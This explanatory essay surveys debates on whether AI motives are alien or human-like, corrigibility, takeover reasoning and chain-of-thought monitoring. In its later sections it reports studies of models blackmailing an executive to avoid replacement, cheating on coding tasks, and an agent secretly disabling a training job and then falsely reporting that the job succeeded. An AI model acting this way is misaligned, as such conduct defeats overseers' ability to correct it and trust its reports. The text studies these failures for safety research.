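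The differences that Yudkowsky and Soares stress also weaken their original comparison. If gradient descent is so unlike natural selection, we can infer little from how far selection missed its target about how far training will miss. The genome's limited capacity may even explain part of the miss, because a genome too small to hold a guide to lying was also too small to hold detailed instructions for maximising descendants. A network's larger capacity lets it fit more closely what developers reward, but also leaves room for a habit of being honest only when someone might check.

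Carlsmith also points out that natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" in pretraining, so even if it doesn't value honesty, later training can build a motive from the concept. Developers can also test for unwanted motives during training. Nobody tested early humans this way, though some fairly simple tests would have shown that they did not value descendants for their own sake. Selective breeding may therefore be a closer comparison, although an AI, unlike a bred animal, might understand the process that is shaping it.

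Much of what people value also comes from culture, which the genome does not limit. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves partly credit Christian universalism with the abolition of slavery. A language model learns from a large written record of human culture. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that culture affected us as it did because of how our brains work, and that a different kind of mind would have reacted to it differently.

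### What follows from a different origin

Pachocki concludes more cautiously that, because AI has an unusual origin, we can't assume it will apply human principles to new situations as a person would. Anyone who relies on human-like behaviour in a new situation therefore needs evidence for it. AI's motives could still resemble ours, because different processes sometimes produce similar things, as when octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with lenses.

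Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do what people ask) from value alignment (whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar). He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run. One way to train for it is to reward behaviour that fits written principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned. Most people who understood why manipulation was wrong would have seen that the same reasons applied to these other actions.

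The other way is to build on the good behaviour that a model has already learned from human text. Pachocki worries that if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it may learn to distort its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. People do this too, so a model could fail in this way without having an alien motive.

Computer security is Pachocki's clearest example of how an AI could be dangerous without surpassing people at everything. An agent that can break into all but the most secure systems can affect much of the world without a body. Uneven abilities also make an AI harder to assess. Pachocki says that as AI overtakes people in more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is.

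If developers can't predict how an AI will behave, they have to watch it closely. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's written reasoning. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

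### How strange AI misbehaviour has been

Carlsmith is not sure that current methods produce strange motives. Fairly simple training has made models behave well in many situations it did not cover, which would be surprising if their thinking were extremely alien. Researchers have also found many familiar concepts inside models, though Carlsmith notes that familiar concepts are easier for researchers to notice.

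Models sometimes deceive people, hide their abilities or resist shutdown, but according to Carlsmith, they have mostly done so for reasons we recognise. Some were trying to be helpful, prevent harm or finish a task, some had slipped into a different persona, and some may have valued power or survival for its own sake. In a talk based on the essay, Carlsmith adds that no model has yet reasoned that it is an alien, that its ideal world would be worthless to people and that it should therefore scheme to take over.

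The strangest evidence Carlsmith discusses comes from tests for scheming that OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo ran. In one transcript, a model considering whether to give a false answer repeatedly writes phrases such as "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade". It also writes that someone may be watching but can't see its internal reasoning. Carlsmith finds this creepy, and people don't think in language like this. But the apparent motive, to cheat without getting caught, is familiar.

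Carlsmith complains that pessimists learn from alarming incidents, such as the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, but not from their absence. Suppose an alarming incident has a 60% chance of occurring if AI motives are strange and a 30% chance if they are not. Seeing one would double the odds that the motives are strange, so seeing none should lower those odds by about 43%.

One reader of the essay replied that good behaviour is weak evidence if both theories predict it, as they may while AI can't escape its developers' control. This is a fair point about behaviour in ordinary use, but it applies less well to the misbehaviour that has occurred, because a model that is already deceiving people has less reason to limit its deception to familiar ends.

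Despite these doubts, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current AI systems have strange motives, and that more powerful systems built in similar ways will too. In the rest of his essay, he considers what would follow if that is true.

### How close an AI's values need to be

Grace disputes the claim that an AI with imperfect values would want a worthless world. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse a ruler than a randomly chosen person.

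Imperfect training may leave a gap between the values developers try to teach an AI and the values it learns. To show that this leads to disaster, one has to show that the gap is too large to be safe, not just that it exists. Grace expects it to be small, since people also learn many of their values from examples, and developers can give an AI more examples than a person gets.

Her best-known comparison is with pictures of faces. Networks that generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose, even though faces could be called "fragile" in the sense that a face without a nose no longer looks normal. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller and different errors.

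The comparison is a good reply to the boredom example, which comes from a time when researchers expected to write an AI's goals by hand. But a face generator produces typical faces, while the AI in the book searches for the best possible world. Suppose a system judges worlds almost as we do but wildly overrates one in every million. It would probably never meet an overrated world if it considered a few at random, but if it searched a billion for the one it rated highest, it would choose one of the thousand or so it overrated. Yudkowsky similarly expects AI to learn some of our values roughly right for the situations in training, but expects its favourite outcome outside those situations to be very different from ours.

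Carlsmith asked an image generator for the most cat-like picture possible and got an ordinary cat. Searching directly for the picture that a network rates most likely to be a cat might produce something much odder. He tentatively considers the direct search the better test, because people don't always know what they would like best either.

He also notes that the usual arguments for fragility seem to prove too much. If any small difference in values becomes disastrous under extreme optimisation, then one person's ideal world should be nearly worthless to another. Some people might accept this conclusion, which would mean that the danger comes from giving anyone unlimited power and that strange motives only make it worse.

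Grace says her argument is weaker if an AI learns to fake the values its developers want while pursuing others, because d could then be any size. The argument she criticises is also weaker if an AI with bad values does not care about the distant future, because it would then have less reason to gather power. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so businesses may have little reason to build AI that does.

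### Corrigible and sovereign AI

Carlsmith is willing to accept that value is fragile, but his main reply is that developers should not build the kind of AI for which this matters most. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if it wants exactly what we would want on reflection, so that we could safely let it shape the whole future without correcting it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but follows instructions and accepts correction or shutdown. Carlsmith argues that strange motives would be disastrous in a sovereign AI but might be tolerable in a corrigible one.

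Even a perfect sovereign AI would take over the world, because control would help it achieve its good aims. Carlsmith wants to avoid any takeover and hopes that corrigible AI will help people decide what to build next. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer corrigible AI in the near term but doubt that anyone can make it work.

People use "corrigible" for several things, from any safe AI that isn't sovereign to an AI that is completely obedient, like a butler. Carlsmith suggests that a conscientious objector might be better than a butler. The objector would refuse to take part in something terrible, but would not stop its developers from retraining it or shutting it down.

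A sovereign AI compares outcomes and aims for the best one, while Carlsmith's corrigible AI rejects certain actions because of what they are, as an honest person refuses to tell a lie even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. The corrigible AI follows its instructions now, even if that leads to a shutdown, after which it can't follow any.

To show why such an AI could be safe even with somewhat strange motives, Carlsmith imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. Human ideas of honesty vary too. Bob and Sally may disagree about far-fetched cases, but if we trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, Bob's slightly different idea of honesty doesn't mean he will lie in it. The AI that values schmonesty only has to reject the dangerous actions it has a chance to take,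 not create the most honest world possible.

Carlsmith also questions the book's explanation of why an AI would try to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI has many complicated preferences, at least one will probably be impossible to satisfy fully. If it had 50 independent drives, each with a 5% chance of being like this, there would be a 92% chance of at least one. (These numbers are invented.) Carlsmith replies that an AI might not have so many drives, and that wanting more of something is not enough to make a takeover attempt worthwhile. The AI would also consider how much it disliked the necessary actions, how bad failure would be and how satisfied it was with its other options. As a rough formula, it would try only if

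pG − (1 − p)F − I > S

Here p is the AI's chance of success, G is how much it wants the power, F is how bad failure would be, I is its reluctance to take the necessary actions, and S is the value of its best acceptable alternative. With G = 10, F = 20, I = 3 and S = 2, the AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above about 83%. Carlsmith thinks the book treats takeover as having almost no downside for the AI. In the formula, this means p is close to 1 and the AI can find a route it has no reluctance to take, so any G greater than S would be enough.

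His reply is therefore strongest for AI of intermediate ability, which people can still restrict. He hopes such AI could do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. The reply is much weaker for an AI that could take over easily.

### How an AI could get around its own rules

Carlsmith accepts that developers will want some AI systems to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over several years. If such a system also has a rule against lying, it may look for a plan that does the same damage without lying. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. An AI with perfectly human scruples could also look for a plan that those scruples happen to allow, so the problem does not depend on strange concepts.

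But strangeness would make the problem worse. An AI that searches through many plans is likely to find any odd gaps in its concept of honesty. An audience member raised this at Carlsmith's talk. Carlsmith often compares AI to image classifiers, which are usually reliable on new pictures even though adversarial images can fool them. Unlike a classifier, which doesn't choose the pictures it sees, an agent that plans chooses which actions to consider, so it could find the exceptions to its own rules without an outside attacker.

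Carlsmith answers that a rule against lying works as a filter. The AI has to reject dishonest plans, not find the most honest one, so it isn't pushed towards an extreme version of honesty. He is right about the rule, but the AI's other goals still give it a reason to look for plans that the rule allows. Carlsmith concedes that developers would have to block enough of the dangerous alternatives, but isn't convinced that this is very hard.

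They would also have to give each rule the right weight. If a rule is too weak, the AI will break it when the stakes are high. If it is absolute, the AI may focus so much on avoiding any chance of breaking it that it stops being useful. The rules would also have to keep an AI that won't lie from building another one that will. And as an AI's understanding of the world changes, a concept it learned earlier may no longer apply in the same way.

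The reader who doubted the evidence from good behaviour also questioned whether training can make an AI care deeply about rules. This reader thinks people follow norms largely because their brains reward them for thinking of themselves as good. Training that mainly rewards results might instead lead an AI to treat rules as obstacles. If so, corrigibility may depend on a human trait after all.

Carlsmith observes that nobody has made a good argument for the "fragility of corrigibility", the claim that small errors in an AI's rules would probably lead it to seize power. This is a reasonable criticism of the book, but it doesn't show that corrigibility is robust.

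### Why strange motives are hard to predict

An AI with strange motives will behave strangely in some situations. Carlsmith argues that this leads to catastrophe only if those situations arise and the strange behaviour is a dangerous bid for power. An AI that started writing nonsense in an unfamiliar situation would be useless but not dangerous. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares show that AI will generalise imperfectly, but they treat any imperfection as fatal.

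His most important concession is that strangeness makes an AI's behaviour harder to predict. If we knew that a system recognised cats just as people do, we could be confident that it would recognise them in new pictures. Without that knowledge, we have to rely on tests, and we need far more confidence in an AI that could destroy the world than in one that sorts photographs. Strange motives could also lead an AI to fake good behaviour, which would make the tests misleading.

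Yudkowsky and Soares also expect tests to fail because a superintelligence would be more intelligent and have more options, so it would constantly face situations unlike its training. Carlsmith replies that an AI's intelligence and options don't have to increase together. Developers could increase its ability while it has no chance to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then give it more freedom. He compares this to getting to know a digital copy of a person before trusting it with an important job. It would be foolish to give the copy an untested drug to make it smarter on its first day.

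This plan needs time and care, which competing companies may not have. A Lawfare review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. At Carlsmith's talk, someone imagined a company that discovers a more brain-like design during very rapid progress and has two months to put it in charge of research before a rival catches up. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for the old design might not work on the new one. Even without such a surprise, he calls it extremely scary to rely on powerful AI whose motives nobody understands, and he wants the first useful systems to help find an alternative quickly.

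## Whether human-like AI would be safer

If strange motives are dangerous because they make an AI's behavior unpredictable, familiar motives might be safer. People have a lifetime of practice at predicting each other. Most children also come to share many of their parents' values without anyone having to write them down.

Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, offers a simpler argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If people can bring about a good future, AI sufficiently like them should be able to as well, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. This shows only that some human-like minds would be good enough. Byrnes adds that some people are making the problem worse, so developers would need to know what makes the people who help different.

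### Why AI might turn out human-like

In 2023, Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued that AI developers' methods tend to produce minds like ours, because developers don't pick designs at random from Yudkowsky's vast space of possible minds. Only a few learning methods work well, and the brain and language models use similar ones. Both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to direct what they do. Most of the researchers who developed this combination weren't trying to copy the brain. Training on human writing then makes AI minds even more like ours.

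Yudkowsky has said that it would be hard to get an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replies that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying strawberries either. Models pick up the tendencies that their training data illustrate, and people have left many examples of moral behaviour and scientific work but none of copying strawberries. An AI with broad, human-like values could treat copying the strawberry as one task among many. Pope thinks it is good if training can't instil every goal equally well, because a method that could do so would make it easy to build an AI obsessed with paperclips.

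Pope also explains our taste for ice cream differently from Yudkowsky. Natural selection gave people circuits that reward sugar, fat and salt, and people acquire a taste for ice cream only because eating it activates those circuits. The lesson for AI would be to avoid rewarding bad actions. Pope admits this is not easy, especially when the reward comes from another network and nobody knows exactly what that network rewards.

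Even if these methods produce only a narrow range of possible minds, those minds can have very different motives. An auditor and an embezzler, for example, have nearly identical brains and may have had the same education. Developers also can't withhold rewards for bad actions they don't notice.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, expects AI to be human-like because of how he thinks the brain learns. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, an essay by Byrnes with replies from Cannell, describes his view of the brain as a "universal learning machine" that uses a single powerful learning method to acquire language, physics and social skills during a person's lifetime. The rival view is that evolution built a separate mechanism for each. If Cannell is right, a machine that learned in a similar way from similar material might develop a similar mind. He thinks training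 on internet text already copies part of human thinking into language models, and that this explains why they share many of our biases. But Centaur showed that a model can reproduce people's choices without using the same process.

Pope and Cannell expect much of the likeness to arise without anyone aiming for it. *Minds Like Ours*, by Shanahan, considers making AI human-like on purpose. Shanahan argues that an AI engineered from first principles would pursue its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore to control, especially if it could improve its own design. The most obvious alternative is to base an AI's architecture on the human brain. Shanahan's main worry about this approach is that an AI capable of empathy might also be capable of suffering.

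### Human motives without human limits

People also seek power, resent mistreatment and abuse authority. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Karpathy argues that natural selection gave us strong drives for power, status and dominance, and that a fundamentally different process shapes AI. An AI that closely copied the brain could have those drives too. A language model has no evolutionary reason to have them, although it may learn to imitate them from human writing.

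Much of what restrains an ambitious person is outside their mind. They get tired, grow old and die, and they need soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. A human-like mind in a computer could copy itself instead of recruiting anyone. Ten thousand copies, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would do a million years of human thinking every year. If one copy developed a useful way of thinking, the others could adopt it at once. Grace may be right that an AI with values in the human range would be no worse a ruler than a randomly chosen person, but few of us would give that person permanent control of the world.

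Byrnes considers whether human decency would survive such an imbalance of power. If people are honest partly because they might get caught, an AI that could always avoid detection might have no reason to be honest. Byrnes first suspects that his own honesty works this way, because he imagines getting caught whenever he is tempted to lie. But he concludes that it depends more on pride in being honest and correct than on fear of getting caught, since he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he happily annoys people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He thinks such pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers design the AI's motives in the right way.

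A mind closer to ours might also be more likely to make people suffer. A paperclip maximiser might kill everyone for resources, but it would have no interest in torture, while people sometimes hurt others out of revenge or for pleasure. Suppose an alien AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of letting us flourish. A human-like AI has an 80% chance of letting us flourish, a 19% chance of killing us and a 1% chance of keeping us alive to torment us. (These numbers are invented.) If flourishing counts as 1, extinction as 0 and torment as −T, the expected values are

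alien AI: 0.05

human-like AI: 0.8 − 0.01T

The human-like AI is the better choice unless torment is more than 75 times as bad as flourishing is good. Some people would say torment is that bad, so a much better chance of survival isn't enough on its own to decide the question.

### Brain-like learning without human sympathy

A brain-like AI would not necessarily have any of these motives, because it could learn as we do and still want different things. Byrnes expects such an AI to plan with a learned model of the world and to use reinforcement learning, which requires a reward function. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem largely determine what people find rewarding, for example by making food rewarding when they are hungry. An AI's programmers could reward anything they liked.

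Byrnes assumes the first brain-like AI would be a "ruthless sociopath". It would pursue its reward, or something loosely related to it, and would lie and cheat whenever that helped. It could understand human feelings very well without caring about them.

Cannell thinks innate drives matter less. He thinks infants learn mainly from curiosity and a drive for "empowerment", roughly having many options in the future. They discover that their parents' thoughts greatly affect them, so they learn to influence those thoughts, and so come to want status. Byrnes believes that people have an innate drive for status, and doubts that an infant could work out which actions would give it more options. The two still agree on a good deal. When Byrnes guessed that fully describing the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code, Cannell thought this sounded reasonable.

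Cannell's account of status is less reassuring about AI than Byrnes's. If a child comes to want status and influence without a special drive for them, an AI that learns similarly might too. This would be a form of instrumental convergence, and it gives no reason to expect the AI to develop sympathy as well.

### What building in sympathy would require

Byrnes traces much of human social behaviour to four kinds of reward:

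| What produces the reward | Towards friends | Towards enemies |
|---|---|---|
| How the other person feels | Sympathy Reward: we want them to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: we want them to suffer |
| How they feel about us | Approval Reward: we want them to like and admire us | Provocation Reward: we want to pick fights with them |

An AI that treated everyone as a friend would have only the two friendly rewards, which would remove one source of cruelty. It could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But Byrnes warns that leaving out a major emotion might interfere with how we briefly simulate other people's feelings. The AI might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

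Sympathy alone would not make an AI safe. An AI that cared only about how much pleasure people felt might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, an outcome Alexander discussed in 2016. Byrnes argues that in people, the desire for approval works against such behavior by developing into pride in being a certain kind of person, such as one who follows social norms and respects what others want.

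To build in these rewards, developers would first need to connect the reward function to the AI's concepts of human emotions. The AI has to learn these concepts, so programmers can't know in advance where in its network they will form. Cannell suggests that evolution solved a similar problem with crude innate detectors, which help the brain find the better concepts it learns later. The brainstem's apparent face detector, for example, actually detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Byrnes leans towards letting an AI learn about people, perhaps from videos, and then searching its network for the emotion concepts.

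The AI would also have to use these concepts when it thinks about people, so Byrnes would make paying attention to people rewarding in itself. Videos could then trigger Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would require conversations with people who judge the AI. Unlike parents of teenagers, developers could choose whose approval mattered to the AI.

Any of this could go wrong. The AI might care as little about people as most of us do about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also learn to seem honest rather than be honest, because seeming honest earns approval.

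Byrnes's preferred way to avoid this last problem is to give the AI a strong dislike of confusion. Someone who loves the taste of wine may come to admire other wine lovers and take pride in being one. In the same way, an AI that enjoyed understanding things might take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes imagines a "disagreeable nerd" that would tell people things they did not want to hear. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives he can think of seem even worse to him.

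The AI's values would also have to last as the world and its understanding change. If rewards keep shaping its reactions, new technology will eventually create situations where the rewards no longer match what the developers intended. If the rewards stop, its old reactions may lose their original meaning as it learns more. Byrnes mostly favours letting the rewards continue, as they do in people.

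Under this plan, the AI would have only the human traits its developers chose. Its safety would depend on whether they chose the right ones and could reproduce them. Doing so would require a better understanding of human motives than anyone has today.

### Blackmail and the familiar story

Experiments have produced clear examples of the recognisable motives Carlsmith described. In a 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic put models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. Some models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder.

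Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a blackmail test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company emails it reads show that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The model can then threaten to reveal the affair unless the executive cancels the replacement.

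*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In one blackmail example, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It reasons that it can't do this after being shut down, so it decides to use the affair, even though it recognises that this could be blackmail. Omohundro's chess robot would reason the same way, so the example doesn't show a human-like fear of death.

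One objection to the study is that the models were playing out a familiar story. An affair, a secret and a deadline could start a thriller, and AI systems often turn on their makers in science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues accept much of this explanation for Claude. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which did not teach it to act as an agent with tools. They think it therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude, though it still did so fairly often as Claude.

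To test this explanation, the researchers trained a base model on stories about AI systems that behave well. The model misbehaved less afterwards, even though the stories were not written to resemble the tests. In an experiment with more training text, including documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These results fit the familiar-story explanation but don't prove it, because the stories and documents could have taught the model better values as well as different expectations.

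Other results support the hope that AI can learn values somewhat as people do. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, brought the rate close to zero, so what the model learned from giving advice carried over to its own actions.

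Kutasov and colleagues also wrote about 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. They hoped the model would learn to respond to new situations as a psychologically healthy person would. Adding these stories to the other training text reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, though the researchers are not sure the psychological content was responsible. This approach is a modest version of Shanahan's idea because developers make the AI's character more human-like without copying the brain.

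Even if the familiar-story explanation is right, it offers limited comfort, because real inboxes sometimes contain affairs and deadlines too.

### Desperation and calm

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* to find out whether anything like emotion drives this behaviour. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then subtracted averages, as in the search for the Assistant axis, to get a pattern of activity for each emotion. Similar emotions had similar patterns. The patterns differed mainly in two ways, which roughly matched how pleasant and how intense people consider the emotions.

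The patterns also respond to meaning. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern becomes more active as the dose rises to a dangerous level, even if the rest of the message stays the same.

The researchers then changed the strength of these patterns during the blackmail tests. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed 22% of the time; the released version rarely does. Anthropic reports that blackmail became more common when the "desperate" pattern was strengthened and less common when the "calm" pattern was. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but with a larger increase the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also led to more blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant.

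In another set of tests, the model had to complete programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. Measuring the pattern might help a developer catch a warning sign that they could miss by reading only the reasoning.

These experiments show that a model's representations of human emotions can affect whether it blackmails or cheats, but not that it feels anything. The representations track whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, including other characters' emotions, and the researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that would amount to a mood. The familiar-story explanation also remains possible, because strengthening the "desperate" representation might simply make the model write about a more desperate character.

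The results also suggest that one part of Byrnes's plan is feasible. Researchers can find emotion concepts in a network and label them, at least in a language model.

### Agents that act on their objections

Some recognisable misbehaviour has occurred outside tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent that offered a change to a public software project. When one of the project's maintainers rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This looks like resentment, but the agent may only have been trying to get its change accepted.

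In their own tests, Lynch and colleagues found agents that broke the rules for what seemed to be moral reasons. They put 12 models in a fictional AI company that was about to remove some of a model's internal representations related to introspection. The agent running the experiment had objected that the model would no longer be able to say it withdrew its consent, but the project lead had overruled the agent. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the team would probably restart the job if it cancelled it, so it secretly replaced a file so that the training would remove nothing, then reported that the job had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when the lead asked direct questions.

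Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never hid theirs. But many models interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. These rates don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario to provoke them in particular models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test.

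In another scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it helped him by deleting the record of the payment. In another, it warned the investors while he was away, although he had told it to stop taking actions.

Making an AI's motives more human could make it kinder without making it easier to control, because the human stories from which it learns about goodness include many heroes who break the rules for a good cause. Many people would admire an employee who warned investors about a fraud, for example, whereas Carlsmith's conscientious objector would refuse to help with the fraud but would not secretly work against the people in charge.

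## Whether the case holds on either assumption

Advanced AI may be dangerous whether or not its mind is like a human one, because human motives would not by themselves make it safe and strange motives would be hard to predict. In 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, presented a version of this argument as the anthropomorphic dilemma. If AI works internally as people do, developers can scale it up very quickly, but if it doesn't, people can't use what they know about one another to understand or steer it.

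The dilemma concerns AI that can do almost any task, including long ones, at least as well as a competent person. Such an AI works like a person if it shares most of the processes that produce human abilities, few of which anyone can yet describe. It doesn't have to get angry, grow old or be slow at arithmetic. An AI could also chat like a person and still count as unlike us, if different processes produce its conversation.

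### Scaling up a human-like mind

A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a mind in a computer could have far more room for ideas. Suppose new ideas come from combining two old ones. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs and ten thousand make about 50 million, so ten times as many ideas give about a hundred times as many pairs. Most would be useless, but Benson-Tilsen suspects that ability would still grow faster than the resources used. A mind that doesn't age could also improve at things people try only a few times in a lifetime, such as choosing a field of research.

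Byrnes defends a more extreme version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). People invented farming, computers and rockets with essentially one brain design, which is simple enough for a small genome to describe. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that no one has discovered yet. He guesses that developers could train a human-level AI of this kind on a single gaming graphics card, and then reach superintelligence with at most 30 person-years of research. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and they would have little time to test it.

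An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes replies that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. That example shows that people can miss a simple idea, but not that this particular idea exists or would need so little computing power. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* disputes the most extreme forecasts, in which AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

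AI may progress quickly whether or not it resembles the human mind. Language models learn very differently from people and have improved quickly, and Benson-Tilsen expects rapid progress of some kind either way.

### Why familiarity with behaviour may not be enough

People understand each other partly by using their own minds as a guide. A coffee cup means much the same to you as it does to me, so I can usually make sense of what you do with one. In Benson-Tilsen's account, this works because the consequences of a concept or goal depend on the rest of the mind, and the rest of your mind resembles mine. An observer of an unfamiliar mind may have only its past behaviour as a guide.

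That record can mislead once an AI applies its abilities in new ways. Suppose a company uses an AI to reduce customer complaints. At first it can only write replies, and it writes good ones. It may have learned to solve customers' problems, or only to lower the number of complaints. Both aims produce the same replies, so a year of good work can't show the company which one the AI has. If the company then lets it redesign the website, an AI with the second aim might hide the complaints form. (Some human managers would do this too, but their colleagues would at least know to watch for it.)

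Benson-Tilsen allows that familiarity is enough if an AI stays in situations like those where people have already observed it. It can also be enough in a new situation if people share the process behind the AI's behaviour, because they can then follow that process themselves. But a very capable AI would probably face many new situations, and an unfamiliar AI would not share that process with people.

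The second condition is also a problem for human-like AI. Nobody has had ten thousand copies of themselves or access to everyone else's thoughts. If developers scaled up a human-like mind that far, our knowledge of ourselves might no longer be a good guide to it. It could then improve quickly and also be hard to understand.

Researchers could instead study an unfamiliar process until they can describe it. This is harder than understanding a process their own minds also use, but it isn't hopeless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual way of adding 36 and 59 was easy to understand once researchers had traced it. Tracing how a model forms a long plan would be much harder.

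### From each branch to catastrophe

The two branches of the dilemma reach different conclusions, fast progress and difficult alignment, and neither is itself a catastrophe. A human-like AI that improved quickly might be kind, so anyone predicting disaster must also argue that its motives would be or become bad and that nobody would correct them in time. An AI that nobody understood would also need harmful aims and the ability and opportunity to act on them. If it improved slowly, developers could restrict it while they studied it.

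Benson-Tilsen admits that the reasoning might be wrong and names some ways the problem might be avoided. Some constraints apply to behaviour whatever produces it. For example, a proof is valid however its author found it, and two parties can keep a contract even if they think very differently. AI might also be easy to understand without being like us, or it might be hard to understand but safe, perhaps because it gives people new options and leaves them to act. Benson-Tilsen worries that all the power behind those options would take effect once people used them, and that such a system might drift towards pursuing its own aims.

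Real systems may also be human-like in some respects and not in others. Byrnes's brain-like AI, for example, would learn as people do but lack their social motives. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he imagines someone without those motives who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns how to get ice cream but feels no urge to fit in or care about Ahmed. Pretraining, by contrast, leads a network to imitate people, because in learning to predict what they write it also learns to write it. Byrnes therefore thinks the niceness of 2025's language models was mostly not a cover for scheming, but is little evidence of how an AI that learns its behaviour from reward alone would act.

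Byrnes uses a partly made-up example to show how much of language models' ability comes from imitation in pretraining. A model's chance of producing a difficult proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all its reinforcement learning. Pretraining would then account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten of improvement. He adds that concern about deception should grow if reinforcement learning comes to contribute more.

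Separating learning from motives gives four combinations, where the dilemma has two:

| | Motives like most people's | Motives unlike most people's |
|---|---|---|
| Learns as people do | A faithful digital copy of a typical person's brain | The AI that Byrnes expects |
| Learns differently | Today's assistants, if the persona selection model is right | Today's assistants, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right |

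The AI that Byrnes expects would combine the worst dangers of both assumptions, since it could improve quickly and would have none of the sympathy that most people feel for others. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), he traces much of the dispute over alignment to opposite predictions about whether future AI will care what others think of it, as most people do. For AI based on language models, he says he doesn't know who is right.

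### When likeness changes the risk

A little arithmetic shows when it matters whether AI is human-like. Let q be the chance that advanced AI is human-like, a the risk of catastrophe if it is, and b the risk if it isn't. Then

total risk = qa + (1 − q)b

Let q be the probability that AI is human-like, a the risk if it is, and b the risk if it isn't. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the total risk from 0.02 + 0.24 = 0.26 to 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. If human-like AI is the more dangerous kind, with a at 0.3 and b at 0.1, the same change in q raises the total risk from 0.14 to 0.26. In general, the change in risk equals the change in q multiplied by a − b, so if a and b are equal, finding out whether AI is human-like doesn't change the total risk.

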